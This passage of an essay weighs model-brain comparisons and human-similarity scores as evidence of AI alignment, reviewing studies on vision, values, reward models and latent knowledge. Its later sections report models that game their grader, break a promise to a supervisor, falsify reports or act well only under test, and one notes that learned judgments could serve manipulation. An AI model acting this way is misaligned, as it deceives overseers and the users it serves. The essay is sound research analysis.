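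The model's output resembled mouse V1 in its overall organization, though many individual responses did not. Its early stages were quite unlike the retina, which has no counterpart to their large group of units that responded strongly throughout every pattern. A later stage made accurate predictions by combining many highly specialized sets of units. These findings count against using the model as a stage-by-stage account of mouse vision, but not against using it to predict the neurons' responses.

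Comparing activity can't show how a part affects the rest of the system. Networks 1 and 3 in the earlier example have identical hidden activity, so every comparison of that activity finds a perfect match. Increasing the activity of the second hidden unit distinguishes them, because it raises the output of network 1 and lowers that of network 3.

A simple intervention is to remove part of a model and check whether the rest can still predict the brain. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* did this with units that respond mainly to one category, such as faces, bodies or places. These units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting responses in the human brain areas that prefer the same categories, even though they look like natural counterparts of those areas.

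This rules out the idea that the model predicts these areas only because it has units with the same preferences. It doesn't show that the units are unimportant to the network, because the researchers fitted a new map after removing them, and other units may have carried the same information. To find out what the units do, researchers would have to remove them while the network performs its task and see which errors it makes.

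For language, *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) accepts a claim about computation only if the model first predicts brain activity better than control features do, and removing a particular quantity from the model then selectively harms those predictions. This is a stricter requirement than a high score, but the intervention affects only the model. It can show that the mapping from model to brain activity depends on the quantity, but not that the brain uses it.

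To test whether two parts play the same role, researchers could disrupt both and compare the effects. Suppose silencing a small region of a monkey's IT makes it worse at recognizing faces but not cars. If a group of units in a network plays the same role, silencing those units should also make the network worse at faces but not cars. A different pattern of errors would count against a shared role even if the two groups' activity matched perfectly. A similar pattern would be much better evidence for a shared role than matching activity, especially if the match held for many regions and for interventions that the researchers had not used to pair the parts. It would still not show how each part works internally.

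## Similarity to people as a measure of AI alignment

Some researchers expect similarity to people to help with AI alignment, which means making a system do what its users and developers intend. Developers can't write down how an AI system should act in every situation, so they give it examples and feedback and rely on it to generalize. A system that groups situations as people do seems more likely to generalize as people would. People should also find its mistakes easier to anticipate, and it should need less feedback to learn what they value. However, evidence that a model shares a computation with the brain would not show that the model is aligned.

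Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, made part of this argument precise. Imagine a teacher who describes a new object only by answering questions such as "Is it more like a dog or a chair?" If the student's own representation would give the opposite answer to a share ε of these questions, the useful information in each answer, in bits, is

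C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

The student then needs about 1/C times as many answers as one that sees objects exactly as the teacher does, or 1.9 times as many when ε is 0.1 and 34 times as many when it is 0.4. When ε is 0.5, the answers give the student no information. Above 0.5 they become useful again, because a student that usually disagrees with the teacher can reverse every answer. The theory therefore predicts that models learn best from a few examples when they are either very similar to people or very dissimilar.

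Sucholutsky and Griffiths found this U-shaped pattern in 491 vision models, which they compared with over 425,000 human similarity judgments. The models most similar to people also performed better on misleading photographs and on sketches and paintings of familiar objects, even after controlling for ordinary accuracy. They concluded that similarity to people is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary. A low similarity score is therefore poor evidence that a model will learn badly.

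### Training vision models on human similarity judgments

Comparing existing models can't show that similarity to people causes the benefits, since the models differ in many other ways. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) changed how similar models were to people. They had noticed that vision models capture close relationships, such as those between dog breeds, but often miss broad ones. One model placed lizards near plants and fruits that had similar colors, textures or backgrounds.

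Human judgments are expensive to collect, so the researchers first built a teacher model to imitate them. They fitted a linear map to a large vision model's features to reproduce people's choices in the THINGS odd-one-out task. The teacher matched 61.7% of the choices in the test data, against a noise ceiling of 66.7%. The researchers then used it to predict choices for many ImageNet photographs in groups of three. They trained other vision models to match the teacher's probabilities for these groups, with a penalty for moving their weights far from the original values.

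The AligNet models were tested on new odd-one-out judgments from 473 people. On groups of very different objects, the original models matched the majority choice 36% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. The AligNet models matched it 66% to 69% of the time, while a typical participant matched the majority of the others 62% of the time. The gains were generally smaller for fine distinctions within a category.

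The training also improved performance on tasks that did not score similarity to people. When the models had to learn categories from one example per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. On a set of photographs that tend to fool image classifiers, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These results are good evidence that human-like similarities can improve generalization in vision, although some of the gain could come from copying a large and capable teacher model, and none of the tests involved goals or values.

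### Learning what people approve of

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested the link to values directly. An agent chose among short descriptions of actions and received a score based on how moral people considered each choice. The agent had to predict the score of an untried action from its similarity to actions it had already tried:

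ŷ = K\*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

Here K holds the similarities among the tried actions, K\* their similarities to the new action, and y their scores. Suppose the agent has tried two small thefts that have a similarity of 0.25 to each other. People scored them −40 and −20 on a scale where 0 is neutral. If the agent gives a third theft a similarity of 0.5 to each, it predicts a score of 0.5 × (−60) / 1.25 = −24. If it gives a similarity of only 0.1, it predicts −4.8 and is more likely to try the theft.

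The researchers compared similarities from about 20 language models with people's similarity judgments. The agent learned from 25 actions over 1,000 rounds, then chose among 25 new ones without further feedback. With more human-like similarities, it earned higher scores and chose fewer actions that people considered immoral. Results were similar for most of ten kinds of judgment, including honesty and fairness. The exception was the difficulty of an action, where human-like similarities did not significantly help with new actions. They also worked poorly when the researchers rewarded the agent for the length of a description, so their advantage is specific to tasks that depend on human judgment.

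More capable language models may have both more human-like similarities and other strengths, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of similarity. Wynn and colleagues also ran simulations in which the agent did steadily worse as they corrupted the similarities more. But those similarities came directly from the scores that the agent had to learn, so they were bound to help. The human data cover only 50 actions and the views of English-speaking internet users in the United States.

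Wynn and colleagues describe human-like representations as helpful but not sufficient for alignment. Their agent acted on people's moral judgments because its reward depended on them. A system with a different goal could learn the same judgments just as quickly and use them to manipulate people.

### Making language models less like the brain

Merlin and Toneva (2026) tried the opposite intervention in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, training small language models to predict brain activity badly. The models were BERT, GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter version of Llama. The brain activity was recorded with fMRI while people read stories. The researchers trained an added component to predict the recordings from a model's activations, and trained the model to produce activations that made those predictions fail. They also kept training the model on word prediction with the same stories,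 so that it would not lose its ability to process language.

For comparison, Merlin and Toneva trained other copies in the same way but shuffled the brain recordings so that they no longer matched the text. They tested both versions on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning and other aspects of language. The less brain-like versions did significantly worse overall than these controls. The effect was clear for BERT and Llama but not for GPT-2. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance with one set of recordings and was inconsistent when the other set was used. Models trained to better predict brain activity beat the shuffled controls in every setting, although in some settings the original models did better still.

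Merlin and Toneva conclude that similarity to the brain is important for language ability. A simpler explanation is that the brain recordings reflect the grammar and meaning of the text, so removing the information that predicts the recordings from a model also removes information about grammar and meaning. Either way, the experiment concerns language ability, which a model that lies fluently needs as much as an honest one does.

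### Human mistakes and latent knowledge

A model that copies people's judgments also copies their mistakes. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment is full of flaws and contradictions, and that matching it perfectly may not always be desirable.

Pooling many people's judgments can remove some of these mistakes. If five raters each make independent errors on 20% of yes-or-no questions, their majority answer is wrong only about 6% of the time. But pooling doesn't help with errors people share. If a convincing fake fools all five raters, the majority is wrong too, and a model that spots the fake loses points for disagreeing.

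*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, poses a problem based on this kind of error. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system can predict what will happen in the vault, but people see only the camera footage. To find out what information the system has, they train a "reporter" that reads the system's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases in which they are confident of the answer.

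Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator reports the information the system has. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer.

| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
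| A thief took the diamond | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief took the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera | The diamond | No | Yes |

Both reporters give the right answer in the first two cases, which people can check. They differ only in the third, where people don't know that anything is wrong. A benchmark that scored agreement with human judgments would rate the human simulator higher, because it makes the same error people do. If the training data included a few such cases with the wrong labels, training would also favor the human simulator.

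Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered several ways to favor the direct translator, such as penalizing complicated reporters, and described cases in which each could fail. They were looking for a method that works even in the worst case, so their argument doesn't show that ordinary training would usually produce a human simulator. Human-like representations might help. If the system's internal concept of a diamond closely matches a person's, translating it should be simple, and a simple reporter may be easier to learn than one that simulates a person. Even so, agreement with people's answers would not be proof of honesty.

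### Models that outperform people

If a model is right more often than people are, that alone can lower its similarity score, and it could match people more closely only by getting more answers wrong. Something similar may already happen in vision, where Linsley and colleagues found that the most accurate image networks predicted activity in the monkey's visual cortex less well than some less accurate ones.

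Researchers can improve the reference by using experts, or by giving people more time, better tools and the chance to check each other's work. This raises the level at which the problem begins, but it also makes every judgment more expensive, and some questions will still be too hard for any group of people to check.

The objection is weaker for questions about what people want, because the answers depend on the people themselves. But even then, a model's prediction might be closer than a person's first answer to what that person would choose after careful thought. A benchmark that uses first answers would penalize the model for this better prediction.

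### Choosing whose answers count

An opinion survey can show that 55% of a population supports a policy, but not how an AI system should respond. The system could support the policy, express support in 55% of conversations, explain both sides, or decline to take a position. Only the second would match the survey closely, and it would be an odd way to treat users. A good score may not even show that the model knows the population's views, since a model that spreads its answers evenly will appear aligned with any evenly divided group.

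Measuring an AI model's similarity to people also requires choosing which people to compare it with. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 widely cited papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 91% did not name a group whose values an AI system should follow, and 79% neither defined nor described values. Most papers (82%) used preferences as a proxy for values, typically choices between two answers from a language model. Only 29 papers reported how many people rated the answers, usually fewer than 100.

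These percentages are less certain than they look. Two of the researchers read each paper and agreed 75% of the time on whether it defined values, but their average kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.22. The focus on preferences also partly reflects how the researchers found the papers. They started from four influential works, all of which used human preferences to train or evaluate models, and collected later papers that cited those works.

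The basic criticism doesn't depend on the exact figures. One of the four works, OpenAI's 2022 paper on training GPT-3 to follow instructions, acknowledged that its method matched the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly OpenAI's labelers and researchers.

Every method of AI alignment involves choosing whose views count, even when a company writes the rules itself. A survey at least makes this choice visible, because its designers can state whom they asked and how many people disagreed. It can also reveal that a model misunderstands a particular group. Used this way, the score is evidence about what people think, and how the system should act still needs a separate justification.

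### When agreement becomes a training target

Many developers train language models toward human approval. They collect pairs of answers, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and train a reward model to predict their choices. They then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of pairs that it ranks as people do. This is a similarity score with human raters as the reference.

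*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that high accuracy is not enough to make a reward model a good teacher. Suppose a language model nearly always gives one of three answers, each equally often. Reward model A ranks them perfectly but scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and its scores differ widely only for nonsense that the language model never writes. Reward model B scores the best answer 1, the second-best 0 and the worst 0.5. B ranks only two of the three pairs correctly, but it pushes the language model much more strongly toward the best answer.

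The researchers measured this push by V, the average variance of the reward over the answers that the language model is likely to give. They showed that the time needed to improve the answers by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3)

If V is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. In a simplified setting, they also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. V depends on the language model as well as the reward model, so the best reward model for one language model may be a poor one for another. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory. Accuracy still matters, because an inaccurate reward model makes it easier for the language model to earn high scores without giving better answers.

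*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a reward model's benchmark score predicts the results of using it. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four. The score predicted performance well when the reward model only had to choose the best of several finished answers. It predicted performance less well in reinforcement learning, where results leveled off among reward models that scored between about 50 and 69. Results could also drop sharply when the reward model and the language model came from different model families. Malik and colleagues therefore warn against simply using the reward model with the highest score.

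RewardBench 2 mostly checks whether answers are correct or follow instructions, because its designers considered human preferences too subjective. Its results are therefore more informative about reward models in general than about their agreement with human raters. Work on reward hacking also suggests that high accuracy on familiar preference data does not guarantee robust alignment, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) summarizes earlier studies as showing the same.

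### Models that side with the grader

A model trained on approval may also learn to pursue the approval itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that follows the developers' intentions. As with the two reporters, a benchmark can't distinguish the two models by measuring agreement in those cases.

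To test whether a model follows the grader or users, the researchers changed what it believes about their preferences. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides, in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. If both copies write in the style they learned the grader prefers, the model is following the grader rather than users. The documents had to give users the opposite preference because a model that learned only what the grader likes might assume that users like it too.

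The researchers checked the method with a form of model recovery. They trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party on all four coding tests for the grader and leadership versions. For the version trained to please users, it identified users on only one test and slightly favored the grader on the other three. The researchers think this version had not fully learned its preference, since the original model already leaned toward the grader.

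They then applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, models from later stages followed the grader's preferences more when these conflicted with those of users or developers. The models' choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, which makes it less likely that later stages were simply better at learning from the documents.

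Another experiment was about honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

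In each case, according to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. A similar pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify reports. An honesty benchmark could therefore give the late model a very good score if the model believed the grader valued honesty, but the score would not show what the model would do under a different grader.

The evidence comes from one training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably, so a negative result for another model might only mean that the documents did not change its beliefs. But the change between early and late stages is stronger evidence than either stage's score alone, because any bias in the documents should affect both.

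### Comparing a model with a trusted version

Similarity scores are more useful for AI alignment when a developer has a reference worth preserving and wants to detect changes from it. Suppose a company has thoroughly tested one version of a model and then updates it. On the same 10,000 prompts, the two versions make different decisions 6% of the time, while harmless updates in the past changed about 2% of decisions. The score doesn't show whether the new version is worse, but from the comparison the company knows which 600 decisions people should examine.

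Comparing an updated model with its old version measures alignment only under certain conditions. The old version must be trustworthy on the behavior being tested, because the new one could match it perfectly and keep all its faults. The test prompts must include situations in which harmful behavior would appear, and developers should not have used those prompts in training. The prompts must also cover more than the subject of the update, because subliminal learning can pass on traits through unrelated data. Finally, a model that recognizes the test may behave like the old version only during the test.

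Developers can also use similarity to help predict the side effects of training. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow single values, such as honesty, and measured how this changed their behavior on other values. They then tested whether the changes were larger for values that the original model represented similarly to the trained value. The best measures of this similarity had a correlation of about 0.45 with the changes, compared with 0.05 for similarity between written descriptions of the values. A correlation of 0.45 is too low for these predictions to replace testing the trained model, but they can help developers decide which side effects to test for first.
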